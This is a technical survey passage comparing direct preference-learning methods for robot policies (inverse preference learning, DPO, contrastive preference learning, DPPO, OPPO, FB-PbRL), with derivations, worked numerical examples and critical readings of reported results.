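In the tabular case, finding r\* with a squared penalty is the same problem as logistic regression with a squared penalty on its weights, which is known to have a single solution. For this to hold, the penalty must cover every possible state-action pair. The practical algorithm can penalize only recorded pairs, uses neural networks, and changes V after a single update of Q. The theorem therefore motivates the procedure but doesn't guarantee that the version used in the experiments converges. Even where the theorem applies, r\* is a compromise between the labels and the penalty, and may differ from the reward the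 person had in mind.

### Training without the penalty

Hejna and Sadigh tested the penalty by setting λ to zero on eight datasets with human comparisons. For the hopping and walking robots, a score of 100 means expert performance. For the robot arm, the score is the percentage of successful attempts.

| Dataset | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 73.6 | 10.4 |
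| Hopper, medium-expert | 74.5 | 52.8 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 59.9 | 4.9 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 108.5 | 58.8 |
| Lift, skilled demonstrators | 97.6 | 85.2 |
| Lift, mixed demonstrators | 87.2 | 52.6 |
| Can, skilled demonstrators | 74.8 | 25.4 |
| Can, mixed demonstrators (can-mh) | 57.6 | 13.8 |

Every score fell without the penalty. Hejna and Sadigh think that the implicit rewards kept growing and that Q exploded with them. That fits the theory, but the penalty also affects how credit is spread, and we can't separate the two effects from the scores alone. Having a penalty seems to matter much more than its exact strength, since in many cases performance changed little unless they altered λ by a large amount.

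### A reward that moves during training

The penalty doesn't make training fully stable. Hejna and Sadigh say a core limitation is that the implicit reward and the policy both change during training. In the two-stage pipeline, the reward model stays fixed while the policy trains offline, but an implicit reward changes whenever V does. In the example, suppose V after the successful grip rises from 4.0 to 4.5. The implicit reward for gripping the can drops from 1.4 to 0.95, and the predicted probability that the person prefers clip A falls from 0.73 to 0.63. Q then has to adjust to fit the same label again, which changes V in turn.

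On some datasets, performance peaked well before the end of training and then declined. Final scores still varied less between runs than those of Hejna and Sadigh's own two-stage baseline (an average standard deviation of 4.8 versus 8.2).

This back-and-forth between Q and V is dynamic programming, which estimates the value of one state from the estimated value of the next. Inverse preference learning still depends on it, even without a reward network. In later work on contrastive preference learning, Hejna and colleagues argued for avoiding dynamic programming because it is unstable, and called the partial-return assumption flawed.

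In one case, inverse preference learning itself no longer needs a value function. If a segment is a single step with nothing after it, V(s′) disappears and Q equals the reward. Hejna and Sadigh show that if both segments also start in the same state, the version based on *Extreme Q-Learning* becomes direct preference optimization, a method for training language models on pairs of answers to the same prompt. Robot segments last many steps and usually start in different states, so this simplification doesn't directly apply to them.

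## How does a comparison become a training signal for the policy itself?

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) set out to train language models on pairs of answers without a reward model or reinforcement learning. They treated a whole answer as a single action, so the problem has only one step and there are no later steps to value. The robot equivalent is a gripper that chooses one grasp, closes on the can, and is finished.

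### One decision from a shared state

In state s the policy picks an action a, receives the reward r(s,a), and the episode ends. Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the usual goal of earning reward without straying far from a reference policy, written μ. The policy should maximize the average of

r(s,a) − α log[π(a|s)/μ(a|s)]

The average of the log-ratio is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two are identical. (The DPO papers write β for α.) The best policy is

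π\*(a|s) = μ(a|s) exp(r(s,a)/α) / Z(s)

where Z(s) is the sum of μ(a|s) exp(r(s,a)/α) over all actions, so that the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for r and put the result back into the goal. The average becomes α log Z(s) minus α times the KL divergence between π and π\*. No choice of π changes Z(s), so the best option is to make the divergence zero by setting π equal to π\*.

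Here are three possible grasps with α = 1:

| Grasp | Reference probability | Reward | Optimal probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From above | 0.20 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| From the side | 0.30 | 1 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| By the rim | 0.50 | 0 | 0.18 | −1.03 |

Z(s) is easy to compute for three grasps. For an arm that takes seven continuous numbers as its command, it is an integral over seven dimensions, and for a language model it is a sum over every possible answer. DPO never computes it. Solving for the reward gives

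r(s,a) = α log[π\*(a|s)/μ(a|s)] + α log Z(s)

In the table, log Z(s) is 1.03, and each reward is its log-ratio plus 1.03. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. The top two grasps differ by 1 whether we subtract the rewards or the log-ratios, so Z(s) cancels. If we replace π\* with the policy being trained, the loss for one comparison is

−log logistic(α log[π(a⁺|s)/μ(a⁺|s)] − α log[π(a⁻|s)/μ(a⁻|s)])

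Training raises the log-probability of the preferred action and lowers that of the rejected one. The weight on each update is α times the probability that the current policy assigns to the wrong ranking of the pair, so pairs that the policy already ranks correctly have little effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler loss without this weighting could make a language model degenerate.

Replacing the reward network with the policy loses no generality. If two reward functions differ by an amount that depends only on the state, they imply the same preferences between actions in that state and the same best policy. Rafailov and colleagues proved that every family of rewards equivalent in this way includes one of the form α log(π/μ). In their summarization test, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for reinforcement learning on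 a reward model.

The cancellation needs both actions to start from the same state, because Z depends on the state. Suppose there are two cans, one within easy reach, where log Z is 3, and one wedged in a corner, where log Z is 1, and the robot earns a reward of 2 on each. The log-ratios are then −1 for the easy can and 1 for the wedged one. A person who compares rewards is indifferent, but the DPO formula predicts that they will prefer the wedged can with probability 0.88. Language models rarely face this problem because both answers respond to the same prompt, but robot clips usually start from different states.

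In the one-step problem, α log Z(s) is V\*(s), the value of the state under the best policy, so α times the log-ratio is r(s,a) − V\*(s), the optimal advantage. A reward of 2 has an advantage of −1 where the robot could have expected 3, and +1 where it could have expected 1. If the person judges by regret, they compare these advantages instead of the rewards, and 0.88 is the correct prediction rather than an error.

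### What remains at the ends of a segment

Robot clips also last for many steps, and the reward of one step no longer determines which action is best. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derived DPO again with each token of an answer as a separate action. If actions have predictable results and there is no discounting, the best policy satisfies this equation at every step:

α log[π\*(a|s)/μ(a|s)] = r(s,a) + V\*(s′) − V\*(s)

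As in the formula for regret, adding up the steps of a segment cancels the values of the states in the middle:

R(σ) = Σ α log[π\*(a|s)/μ(a|s)] + V\*(first state) − V\*(last state)

For a language model, both leftover terms disappear from the comparison. The two answers share a prompt, so they have the same first value, and each ends in a terminal state whose value is zero. The terms generally remain for two-second robot clips, which can start in different states and stop before the task is finished.

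The leftover terms can matter a lot. The robot 10 steps from its goal collected a reward of −3 whether it walked toward the goal or away, but its last state was worth −7 when it walked toward the goal and −13 when it walked away. Ignoring the small effect of randomness in the policy, the summed log-ratios are 0 and −6, so a DPO-style loss predicts a 0.998 probability of preferring the clip where the robot approaches the goal. Someone comparing total reward would be indifferent. To fit that person's labels, training would have to make the policy about as likely to walk away as to approach.

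One remedy is to keep the end terms and learn them. *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (2017) used a similar relation for ordinary reinforcement learning, where the rewards are known. Its algorithm trains a policy and a value network together so that the relation holds along recorded stretches of any length. Doing this for comparisons would bring back the value network, one of the networks that direct methods are meant to remove.

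A second remedy, proposed by Shi, Yuan and colleagues in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024), penalizes differences in how often the policy visits each state-action pair, rather than in its choices within each state. This makes the normalizing term the same in every state, so it can cancel. They also adjust for length, because the preferred and rejected attempts may differ in their number of steps. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) also uses visit frequencies, and relies on predictable transitions to simplify the result. However, a loss written in visit frequencies is harder to evaluate on a robot, because a policy network outputs action probabilities, while visit frequencies also depend on the robot's surroundings.

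A robotics team can also collect comparisons for which the end terms cancel. *From r to Q* shows that DPO can learn the best policy for any per-token reward if the two options start in the same state and run until they finish. The team could reset the arm to the same position before each attempt and show people complete attempts. But it could then no longer use the short clips that made Christiano and colleagues' labels quick to collect.

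All of this still depends on actions having predictable results. If a grip sometimes slips by chance, the step equation holds only on average over the possible next states, and the sum retains a term for the good or bad luck at each step. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) argues that for general problems it is often hard, and may be impossible, to find a formula like DPO's that links the reward to the best policy everywhere. Its algorithms use comparisons to estimate which small changes would improve the current policy.

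### Contrastive preference learning

Contrastive preference learning (CPL) keeps the end terms instead of canceling them. Hejna and colleagues assume that the person judges by regret, which makes these value terms part of the score.

The derivation starts from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning without a reference policy, where the best policy picks actions in proportion to exp(Q\*(s,a)/α). For the probabilities to add up to 1, we have to divide by the sum of these terms, and in this framework that sum is exp(V\*(s)/α). So

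π\*(a|s) = exp([Q\*(s,a) − V\*(s)]/α) = exp(A\*(s,a)/α)

and therefore

A\*(s,a) = α log π\*(a|s)

The regret model scores a segment by its summed optimal advantages, which Hejna and colleagues discount by γᵗ at step t. Replacing each advantage with a log-probability gives a model of human preferences that contains nothing but the best policy. Training fits the policy network to that model by minimizing, for each comparison,

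−log logistic(Σ⁺ γᵗ α log π(a|s) − Σ⁻ γᵗ α log π(a|s))

where Σ⁺ runs over the steps of the preferred segment and Σ⁻ over those of the rejected one.

For the two clips of the robot and the can, suppose that α and γ are both 1, that the robot chooses from a short list of actions, and that the policy currently gives these probabilities:

| Step | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Clip A: drifts left | 0.22 | −1.5 |
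| Clip A: grips the can | 0.61 | −0.5 |
| Clip B: comes straight down | 0.67 | −0.4 |
| Clip B: knocks the can over | 0.07 | −2.6 |

The log-probabilities add up to −2 for clip A and −3 for clip B. The predicted probability that the person prefers clip A is logistic(−2 + 3) = 0.73. They did prefer it, so the loss is 0.31. If they had chosen clip B, the loss would have been 1.31. An update that raises both log-probabilities in clip A by 0.1 and lowers both in clip B by 0.1 raises the predicted probability to 0.80 and lowers the loss to 0.22.

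The update is much like behavior cloning, except that it makes the actions in the rejected clip less likely. It uses neither the value of the next state nor a reward that changes during training, so it avoids the back-and-forth between Q and V that causes problems in inverse preference learning. Like cloning, it does not separate good actions from bad ones within a clip. It makes the leftward drift more likely along with the grip, and the straight approach in clip B less likely along with the collision. Other comparisons have to correct these errors.

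Hejna and colleagues considered the more obvious method of fitting a network to the advantages first and then turning it into a policy. But exp(A\*/α) must add up to 1 over all actions in every state. An ordinary network doesn't satisfy this condition, and enforcing it over continuous actions is intractable. A policy satisfies it by construction, because probabilities always add up to 1. This also fixes the constant that comparisons leave undetermined. Inverse preference learning needs a penalty to stop its implicit rewards from drifting upward, but a policy can't make every action in a state more likely at once. It can still make all the recorded actions more likely at the expense of unrecorded ones, which is one reason practical versions of CPL reduce the weight of the rejected segment.

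The temperature α sets how random the best policy is, and it also converts log-probabilities into the units of the person's judgments. If people choose clip A 73% of the time, the two clips' summed log-probabilities must differ by 1 at α = 1 and by 10 at α = 0.1, so at a low temperature even a mild preference requires a large difference in log-probability.

### The version with a reference policy

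CPL can also use a penalty for leaving a reference policy. The best policy is then μ(a|s) exp(A\*(s,a)/α), and the loss contains log-ratios instead of log-probabilities:

−log logistic(Σ⁺ γᵗ α log[π(a|s)/μ(a|s)] − Σ⁻ γᵗ α log[π(a|s)/μ(a|s)])

Suppose the reference policy's log-probabilities add up to −2.5 for clip A and −2 for clip B. The summed log-ratios are then 0.5 and −1, and the predicted preference for clip A rises from 0.73 to 0.82. The prediction now reflects how much the policy has raised the probability of clip A's actions and lowered that of clip B's, compared with the reference.

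Hejna and colleagues obtain μ by behavior cloning on the recorded data. This loss assumes that people measure regret against the best policy that stays close to μ. Hejna and colleagues suggest this might be true of people who see only a fixed set of behaviors and don't imagine much beyond them. In their tests, the labels came from the model without a reference, and the loss with μ still worked in many settings. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) also uses this form of the CPL loss.

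A reference policy μ also helps with continuous actions, where π(a|s) is a probability density and so depends on the units. Measuring a movement in centimeters rather than meters lowers its log-density by log 100, or about 4.6, at every step. This shift always cancels in the ratio π/μ, but in the plain loss it cancels only if the two segments have the same length.

### DPO as a special case, and a link to contrastive learning

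If every segment is a single step with nothing after it, the optimal advantage is r(s,a) − V\*(s). If both segments also start in the same state, V\*(s) cancels in the comparison, and the regret-based preference model becomes the reward-based one that DPO assumes. The CPL loss with a reference policy is then exactly the DPO loss. For longer segments from different states, Hejna and colleagues describe CPL as essentially a multi-step generalization of DPO.

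Total reward and regret make identical predictions in the one-step case, so we can't use DPO's success with language models to determine which describes people better. Nor is that success evidence that the multi-step loss will work on robots, where the two make different predictions.

CPL takes its name from contrastive learning, which trains a network to pick out a matching example from a group of non-matching ones. People can rank several segments instead of comparing two. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to this case by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The person picks the best segment, then the best of those that remain, and so on, each time with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Write S(σ) for the score of a segment, meaning its discounted sum of α log π(a|s). The loss for a ranking of K segments from best to worst is

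−Σₖ log( exp S(σₖ) / [exp S(σₖ) + exp S(σₖ₊₁) + … + exp S(σ_K)] )

Suppose a third clip scores −4, and the person ranks clip A first, clip B second and the third clip last. The policy gives clip A a probability of 0.67 of coming first, and clip B a probability of 0.73 of beating the third. The loss is 0.41 + 0.31 = 0.72. With only two clips, this loss reduces to the ordinary CPL loss.

Each term of this sum has the form of InfoNCE, a widely used contrastive learning loss that compares the score of one positive example with the scores of a set of negatives. In CPL, the positive is a segment, the negatives are all the segments ranked below it, and the score comes from the policy. Rafailov and colleagues derive a ranking version of DPO in the same way.

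If a person has ranked all the segments in a training batch, every pair provides a comparison, so 16 segments yield 120 pairs. Hejna and colleagues used all the pairs in their experiments with images and saw a slight improvement on some tasks. They also expected CPL to scale well because contrastive learning has worked with very large datasets and networks. That is reasonable, but CPL needs someone to say which segment was worse, while a contrastive image model can draw negative examples at random from its data.

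### What the theorems guarantee

Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL always learns the optimal advantage function of some reward function, however few comparisons it has (the consistency proposition). They also prove that, with unlimited comparisons from a person who follows the regret model, CPL recovers the best policy for that person's own reward (Theorem 1).

The consistency proof starts with any policy π and sets the reward to r(s,a) = α log π(a|s). Under this reward, the maximum-entropy return of any other policy is −α times its KL divergence from π, summed over the states it visits. That return can't exceed zero, and π itself achieves zero, so π is optimal for this reward and α log π is the optimal advantage under it.

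This rules out the reward-collecting loops that Knox and colleagues described, because no loop can have a positive expected return when the advantages are log-probabilities and the randomness bonus is included. The proposition can't be used to infer what the person wants, though. Its proof works for every policy that gives each action some probability, so even a randomly initialized network is optimal for some reward.

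Theorem 1 makes the stronger claim that, with unlimited data, the policy's predicted preference probability for each pair of segments must match the person's actual one. The learned and true advantages, summed over segments of a given length, can therefore differ only by a constant. Even with unlimited data, the loss doesn't fall to zero, because people are inconsistent. If someone prefers segment A to segment B 73% of the time, no prediction gets the average loss for that pair below 0.58.

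The proof gets from sums to single steps by adding up the matching equations over all possible last actions and using the fact that exp(A/α) sums to 1 in each state. As written, this step is exact only for γ = 1, because with discounting the last advantage is multiplied by γᵗ, and exp(γᵗA/α) no longer sums to 1.

When segments are identical except for the last action, the person's choice probabilities determine the differences between the advantages of those actions. The requirement that the action probabilities add up to 1 then determines the advantages themselves. If there are three actions, and each has an advantage 1 lower than the one before, their probabilities at α = 1 must be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Once the advantages of the last step are known, the same argument applies to the step before it.

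### How the premises hold up

Theorem 1's first premise is unlimited comparisons, because it relies on knowing how often the person would prefer each segment. A single label can't establish that frequency. Even with 100 independent labels of the same pair, the estimate of a true 73% preference would be uncertain by about nine percentage points either way, and robot datasets usually have one label per pair. If segment A wins its only comparison, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the segments widens, from 0.31 at a gap of 1 to 0.007 at a gap of 5, and it never reaches a minimum. A reward model has the same problem, but a separate stage determines how far to shift the policy in response. In CPL the policy itself determines the gap, so overconfidence about the labels directly makes the robot's behavior less random.

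Full coverage is a much less realistic premise. The proof requires every segment the robot could produce, including pairs that differ in a single action, and recorded segments from a real arm almost never overlap in this way. In the example, the log-probabilities of clip A were −1.5 for the drift and −0.5 for the grip. Swapping them leaves the sum at −2 and the loss at 0.31, but the policy would now drift left with probability 0.61 instead of 0.22. Other clips are needed to determine which step deserves the credit. Taranovic and colleagues make this objection to networks that learn advantages from whole segments, and it applies equally to a policy that learns from the same sums.

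There is some evidence that comparisons of whole outputs can train a policy to distinguish the good parts from the bad. Rafailov and colleagues trained a language model with DPO on comparisons of whole summaries, then looked at the implicit reward of each token. When they changed the salary and job level in a correct summary, the wrong salary and job title received low rewards, while the rewards for the other words stayed similar. They showed this in only a handful of examples and called for a larger study. A language model also starts with broad knowledge of which words carry meaning, and the same words appear in thousands of comparisons, while an exact combination of a robot's joint angles may appear only once.

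Besides affecting the optimal advantage, the discount factor sets the weight of each step in the CPL loss. In a 64-step segment with γ = 0.99, the last step counts for 53% as much as the first, and with γ = 0.9 it counts for about a thousandth as much. The same mistake can therefore matter a lot or hardly at all, depending on where the clip starts. Hejna and colleagues list the need to know the person's discount factor as a limitation, since it would be difficult to communicate. Language-model training mostly avoids the issue. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that nearly all language-model implementations set γ to 1 because the reward applies to the whole response, whereas standard reinforcement learning needs discounting to learn over many steps.

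The premise about optimality is less obvious, because CPL needs regret measured against the best maximum-entropy policy, which is optimized for randomness as well as return. Knox and colleagues tested ordinary regret, measured against a policy that maximizes return alone. The two differ, for example, when several actions are equally good. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle equally well on either side. An ordinary rater sees no regret in going left. But the best maximum-entropy policy gives each side a probability of 0.5, so the advantage of going left is α log 0.5, or about −0.69α. The advantage is negative because having two options makes the state more valuable, and committing to either one loses that extra value.

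One such step makes little difference, but the shortfall adds up. If a 64-step clip offers two equally good actions at every step, its undiscounted score at α = 0.1 is −4.4, even if the robot acts perfectly. Another perfect clip, with only one good action at each step, scores close to 0. A rater who judges by ordinary regret would call the clips equal, but CPL predicts a 99% preference for the second. Lowering α to 0.01 reduces this to 61%, but then the summed log-probabilities of two clips must differ by 100 to produce a 73% preference. Hejna and colleagues' main experiments couldn't reveal this problem because they used labels generated from the advantages of a maximum-entropy policy.

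Theorem 1 also assumes that the policy network can represent the best policy. A policy that outputs a single bell curve over steering angles can't put half its probability on each side of the obstacle and may favor the middle.

CPL's whole derivation assumes that the person judges by regret. If they actually compare rewards, CPL makes the mistake in Marklund and Van Roy's example of the good and bad states. When the compared clips are single steps from the same state, it learns a policy proportional to exp(r(s,a)/α), which accounts only for the immediate reward. Longer clips reduce the problem but don't remove it, because they still leave out whatever happens after they end.

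If the person judges by regret, CPL has an advantage over multi-step DPO when the results of actions are unpredictable. The equation A\* = α log π\* doesn't involve the next state, so the sum contains no terms that depend on luck. But the person also has to ignore luck. If they reject a well-aimed grasp because the can happened to slip, CPL will make the policy less likely to aim well.

Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, agree that people judge by regret but argue that the optimal advantage doesn't measure it, because Q\*(s,a) is the value of taking action a and then acting optimally. They define regret as V\*(s) − Q(s,a), where Q is the value under the behavior policy. By this definition, when a clumsy robot brings its gripper right up to the can, the move has some regret even if it was optimal, because Q accounts for the robot's later mistakes.

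In the maximum-entropy framework, their score for an action is CPL's α log π\*(a|s) minus a penalty for how far the behavior policy will deviate from the optimal policy afterward. If the behavior policy is optimal, the penalty is zero and the two scores are equal. They conclude that CPL treats every recording as the product of an optimal policy, and so can wrongly attribute the effects of a bad policy to randomness in the environment.

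Part of this dispute is about the definition of regret. Hejna and colleagues' score matches regret as Knox and colleagues defined it, since that definition also assumes optimal behavior after the segment ends. Assmus and colleagues raised the substantive question of whether people give a robot credit for what an expert could do next or for what this robot is likely to do. Cho and colleagues' loss can represent the second kind of judgment, but using it requires knowing which policy produced each segment.

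## Which direct methods make no use of advantages or regret?

DPPO needs neither an optimal advantage nor any information about which policy produced a segment. It measures how far the policy's own actions are from the recorded ones and averages over the k steps of the segment:

d(π,σ) = (1/k) Σ E‖ã − a‖

Here ã is an action the policy would take in the recorded state, a is the recorded action, and ‖ã − a‖ is the straight-line distance between the two commands. The policy should be nearer to the preferred segment than to the rejected one, so An and colleagues minimize, for each comparison,

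−log logistic[λ d(π,σ⁻) − d(π,σ⁺)]

The factor λ, between 0 and 1, stops the policy from drifting away from both segments at once.

Suppose the policy's actions differ from the recorded ones by 0.5 and 0.3 in the two steps of clip A, and by 0.2 and 1.0 in clip B. The average distances are 0.4 for clip A and 0.6 for clip B, and at λ = 0.5 the loss is 0.74. If an update moves the policy 0.1 closer to each recorded action in clip A and 0.1 farther from each one in clip B, the loss falls to 0.67.

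DPPO can learn from old recordings because, unlike Wilson and colleagues' method, it doesn't require the two segments to start in the same state or come from the policy being trained.

DPPO's loss is closer to that of contrastive preference learning (CPL) than its motivation suggests. If a policy aims for one action in each state, and its probability density falls off as exp(−distance) from that action, then its log-probability is minus the distance, plus a constant that cancels between segments of equal length. With γ = 1 and α = 1/k, CPL would then minimize exactly DPPO's loss at λ = 1. Like CPL, DPPO also has trouble dividing credit within a segment.

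DPPO never estimates regret, but it also works best with the labels CPL assumes, where people prefer the segment with the better actions. Suppose people prefer one segment only because its gripper started next to the can, while in the other segment the gripper took the best possible path from farther away. DPPO will push the policy away from that path. A person who judged by regret would have called the pair a tie.

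### Labeling the unlabeled data

An and colleagues train a preference predictor on the few human labels they have, then use it to label pairs of unlabeled segments. The predictor is a transformer, the type of network behind language models. It turns each step into a vector, combines the vectors, and outputs one score for the whole segment. It can therefore represent the preferences of a person who cares mostly about how a segment ends, which a sum of separate step rewards can't easily do.

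The policy then trains on the predicted winners, so a predicted preference of 0.51 counts as much as one of 0.99. An and colleagues list this loss of information as a limitation, along with the lack of any model of labeling errors.

With so few labels, the predictor sometimes strongly preferred one of two nearly identical segments. To prevent this, its training loss includes a smoothness penalty:

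ν [P̂(σ ≻ σ′) − 0.5]²

The segment σ′ comes from the same recording as σ, shifted by a random number of steps. Segments are 100 steps long and the shift has a standard deviation of 20, so most pairs overlap heavily. At ν = 1, the penalty is 0.16 for a predicted preference of 0.9 and only 0.01 for one of 0.6. The penalty is sensible for walking, where one second looks much like the next. It is riskier for the can task, because a shift of five steps can determine whether the segment includes the collision.

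On one hopping dataset, performance depended on both λ and the smoothness penalty, but not on their exact strength. An and colleagues also added the penalty to their two-stage baseline, a transformer reward model followed by Implicit Q-Learning:

| Tasks | Two-stage | Two-stage with penalty | DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen (simulated hand) | 48.0 | 51.8 | 75.7 |
| Kitchen | 44.1 | 49.4 | 51.0 |

The penalty accounts for most of DPPO's lead on the kitchen tasks but little of it on the pen tasks. The kitchen result is less certain because the paper reports the same mean and spread for both kitchen datasets, which may be a copying error.

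### Is the predictor a reward model under another name?

There is a good case that DPPO's predictor is itself a reward model. It learns from the same comparisons as a reward model, with the same kind of loss, and it gives every segment a score. It also brings back the tuning that Hejna and Sadigh wanted to avoid. In a language-model experiment, An and colleagues gave the same predictor to DPPO and to PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that used the predictor's output as the reward to maximize. Human judges preferred DPPO's answers to the original model's in 69.7% of 300 trials, and PPO's in 66.7%. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

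The case against calling DPPO's preference predictor a reward model rests on how its scores are used. DPPO never divides a segment's score among its steps, so it avoids the errors in step rewards that build up in the two-stage pipeline. In offline training, the predictor compares only recorded segments, and DPPO uses only which one scores higher, so scoring a bad segment far above a better one does no more harm than scoring it slightly above. A policy trained by online reinforcement learning, by contrast, can move toward whatever behavior the reward model overrates.

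DPPO's predictor counts as a reward model if the term covers any separate network that scores behavior. By that definition, DPPO is a two-stage method without the reinforcement learning. It still avoids converting segment scores into step rewards, but if the predictor is wrong about which segment is better, the policy will copy that mistake.

### Searching for a context vector

Kang, Shi and colleagues (2023) proposed offline preference-guided policy optimization (OPPO) in *Beyond Reward*. OPPO first learns to imitate all the recordings, good and bad, and then uses the comparisons to select which kind of behavior to reproduce. It does not push the policy away from any behavior.

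An encoder compresses each recorded trajectory into a context vector z of 8 or 16 numbers. A policy π(a|s,z) learns to reproduce the trajectory's actions from the states and z, so this is behavior cloning with a description of what to copy. OPPO then looks for z\*, the context that the policy will receive when the robot runs. For each comparison it minimizes

max(‖z\* − z⁺‖ − ‖z\* − z⁻‖ + 1, 0)

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the contexts of the preferred and rejected segments. If z\* is 2 away from z⁺ and 2.5 away from z⁻, the loss is 0.5. It reaches zero once z⁻ is at least 1 farther away than z⁺. The comparisons also adjust the encoder, and imitation and search alternate throughout training.

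The method assumes that people imagine an ideal trajectory and prefer whichever segment resembles it more. Kang and colleagues say this is close to regret, since both compare behavior with an ideal. But a single z\* can't resemble every optimal route, even though all of them have zero regret. If passing an obstacle on the left is as good as passing it on the right, z\* has to favor one side or lie between the two, where the policy may have nothing to copy.

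On nine datasets of simulated hopping, walking and running, the policy's scores totaled 717.7 with z\*, 581.9 with the context of the best recorded trajectory and 448.9 with that of the worst. This shows that the search finds a more useful context than the best trajectory's. Kang and colleagues also infer that their policy generally beats every trajectory in the data, but the comparison doesn't show this, because 581.9 is the policy's score when it imitates the best trajectory, which may be much lower than the trajectory's own score.

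These runs used 50,000 labels generated from the true reward, far more than people would provide. With 500 labels, OPPO's total score on the three hopping datasets fell from 283.1 to 250.9. With real human labels, its scores on four robot-arm datasets totaled 355.3, against 298.7 for a two-stage baseline. Most of that gain came from one dataset, can-mh (86.7 against 50.5). Each score is an average over only three runs.

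When Kang and colleagues stopped using the comparisons to adjust OPPO's encoder, the contexts of good and bad trajectories became mixed together on eight of the nine datasets, but the total score fell only from 717.7 to 679.8. Most of OPPO's performance therefore seems to come from imitation plus a search over contexts, and using preferences to shape the space of contexts seems to add a modest amount.

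### Pretraining on unlabeled behavior

A context in OPPO summarizes behavior that someone has recorded, so the policy has little to work with if all the recordings are poor. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, use a vector that specifies a task instead. Their method, FB-PbRL, first trains two networks on unlabeled data. The backward network B(s) describes a state by a list of 50 or 100 features. The forward network F(s,a,z) predicts the discounted total of those features over the future, if the robot takes action a and then follows the policy for task z. For a reward equal to z·B(s), the weighted sum of the features, the Q-function is simply

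Q(s,a) = F(s,a,z)·z

For example, there could be two features, one for the can being in the bin and one for it being on the floor. If F is (3, 1) for gripping the can and (1, 4) for a careless swipe, the task z = (1, −1) gives gripping a Q-value of 2 and swiping a Q-value of −3, so the policy grips the can. Changing z produces a policy for another task without more training.

Comparisons can select z. The average reward in a segment is z·B̄(σ), where B̄(σ) is the average of B over its states. With these averages as scores, the Bradley-Terry loss becomes

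−log( exp(z·B̄(σ⁺)) / [exp(z·B̄(σ⁺)) + exp(z·B̄(σ⁻))] )

This loss has the same form as SimCLR's, a standard contrastive loss for images, with z as the anchor, the preferred segment as the positive example and the rejected segment as the only negative. The equivalence holds only if the person's reward is a weighted sum of the features. The features must also be uncorrelated and equally scaled across the data, which pretraining encourages. If B stays fixed, the search for z is a small logistic regression with a convex loss.

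FB-PbRL avoids training a new reward network from scratch on a few comparisons. Yang and colleagues say the method avoids learning a reward model, but in their derivation z is the list of weights in a linear reward function, and the loss is the usual one, which assumes that people compare total reward. FB-PbRL also keeps a Q-function and trains its policy to maximize it.

Searching for z alone often gave a vector far from that of any recorded segment. The full method therefore continues to train F, B and the policy around the current z, and uses the preference loss to adjust both z and B. The practical version replaces the product z·B̄(σ) with cosine similarity, which ignores the length of B̄(σ), so it matches the Bradley-Terry loss only approximately.

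Yang and colleagues tested it on 16 simulated tasks, using recordings from an agent that had explored without any goal. A program with access to the true reward labeled 2,000 pairs per task. The table gives the average return over the four tasks in each domain, recalculated from the individual scores because two of the printed averages don't match them.

| Domain | DPPO | OPPO | Best two-stage baseline | FB-PbRL, search only | Full FB-PbRL |
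|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 202 | 251 | 313 | 424 | 622 |
| Walker | 242 | 247 | 254 | 533 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 309 | 569 | 631 | 663 | 847 |
| Point in a maze | 16 | 24 | 337 | 69 | 571 |

The gaps are large, but they are weaker evidence about preference learning than they seem, because the methods also differ in how they choose actions. DPPO and OPPO imitate recorded actions, and the two-stage baselines use Implicit Q-Learning, which also imitates recorded actions but weights them differently. Data from aimless exploration contain few actions worth imitating. FB-PbRL can choose actions that its Q-function rates highly even if they are rare in the data.

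A fairer test paired the same pretrained networks with an ordinary reward model. That version scored 537 on Cheetah, 601 on Walker and 714 on Quadruped, above every earlier method. On Cheetah and Walker, pretraining accounts for more of the improvement than the contrastive loss.

Pretraining also reduced the need for labels. On Quadruped, cutting the comparisons from 2,000 to 200 lowered the score by only about 10%, in a version of the test with much shorter segments. The method took more computing time than one of the two-stage baselines (68.5 hours in total for four Walker tasks, compared with 44), although the pretraining can be reused for further tasks.

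The simulated rater followed total reward exactly, as FB-PbRL assumes, but real people may not. Yang and colleagues found that 55% to 60% of the human labels for the pen tasks contradict the true reward. FB-PbRL still scored 70.2 and 89.0 on the two pen datasets, close to DPPO on one and ahead of it on the other. Either people judged the pen by something other than its reward, or much of the performance came from imitation, since FB-PbRL includes a behavior cloning term on these tasks.

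### What the methods can guarantee

CPL provably recovers the best policy if people judge by regret and the comparisons are unlimited. DPPO has no such theorem, and a case where it fails is easy to construct. Suppose a robot can steer left (−1), straight (0) or right (+1), and there is an obstacle straight ahead. People always prefer left to straight and right to straight, and the data hold equal numbers of both comparisons. With a policy that chooses a single action in each state, as An and colleagues used, the loss at λ = 0.5 is lowest when the policy steers fully to one side. At λ = 0.1, their setting for the pen and kitchen tasks, the loss is lowest when the policy steers about 0.36 to one side, which may still hit the obstacle, and more labels of the same kind wouldn't change this.

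OPPO has no guarantee of this kind either. Its result depends on how the encoder arranges the trajectories and on whether the policy can follow a context that doesn't come from any recorded trajectory.

For FB-PbRL, Yang and colleagues sketch a proof that the policy's shortfall has two parts. One shrinks as the comparisons grow in number and variety, and the other is the error left by pretraining. The sketch covers only the search for z with fixed networks, but the best results came from fine-tuning. It also assumes that pretraining produced a near-optimal policy for every possible reward, which is unrealistic if the data don't cover the whole environment. In the maze, the recordings rarely reached the bottom-right room, and full FB-PbRL scored 6 out of a possible 1,000 on reaching it.

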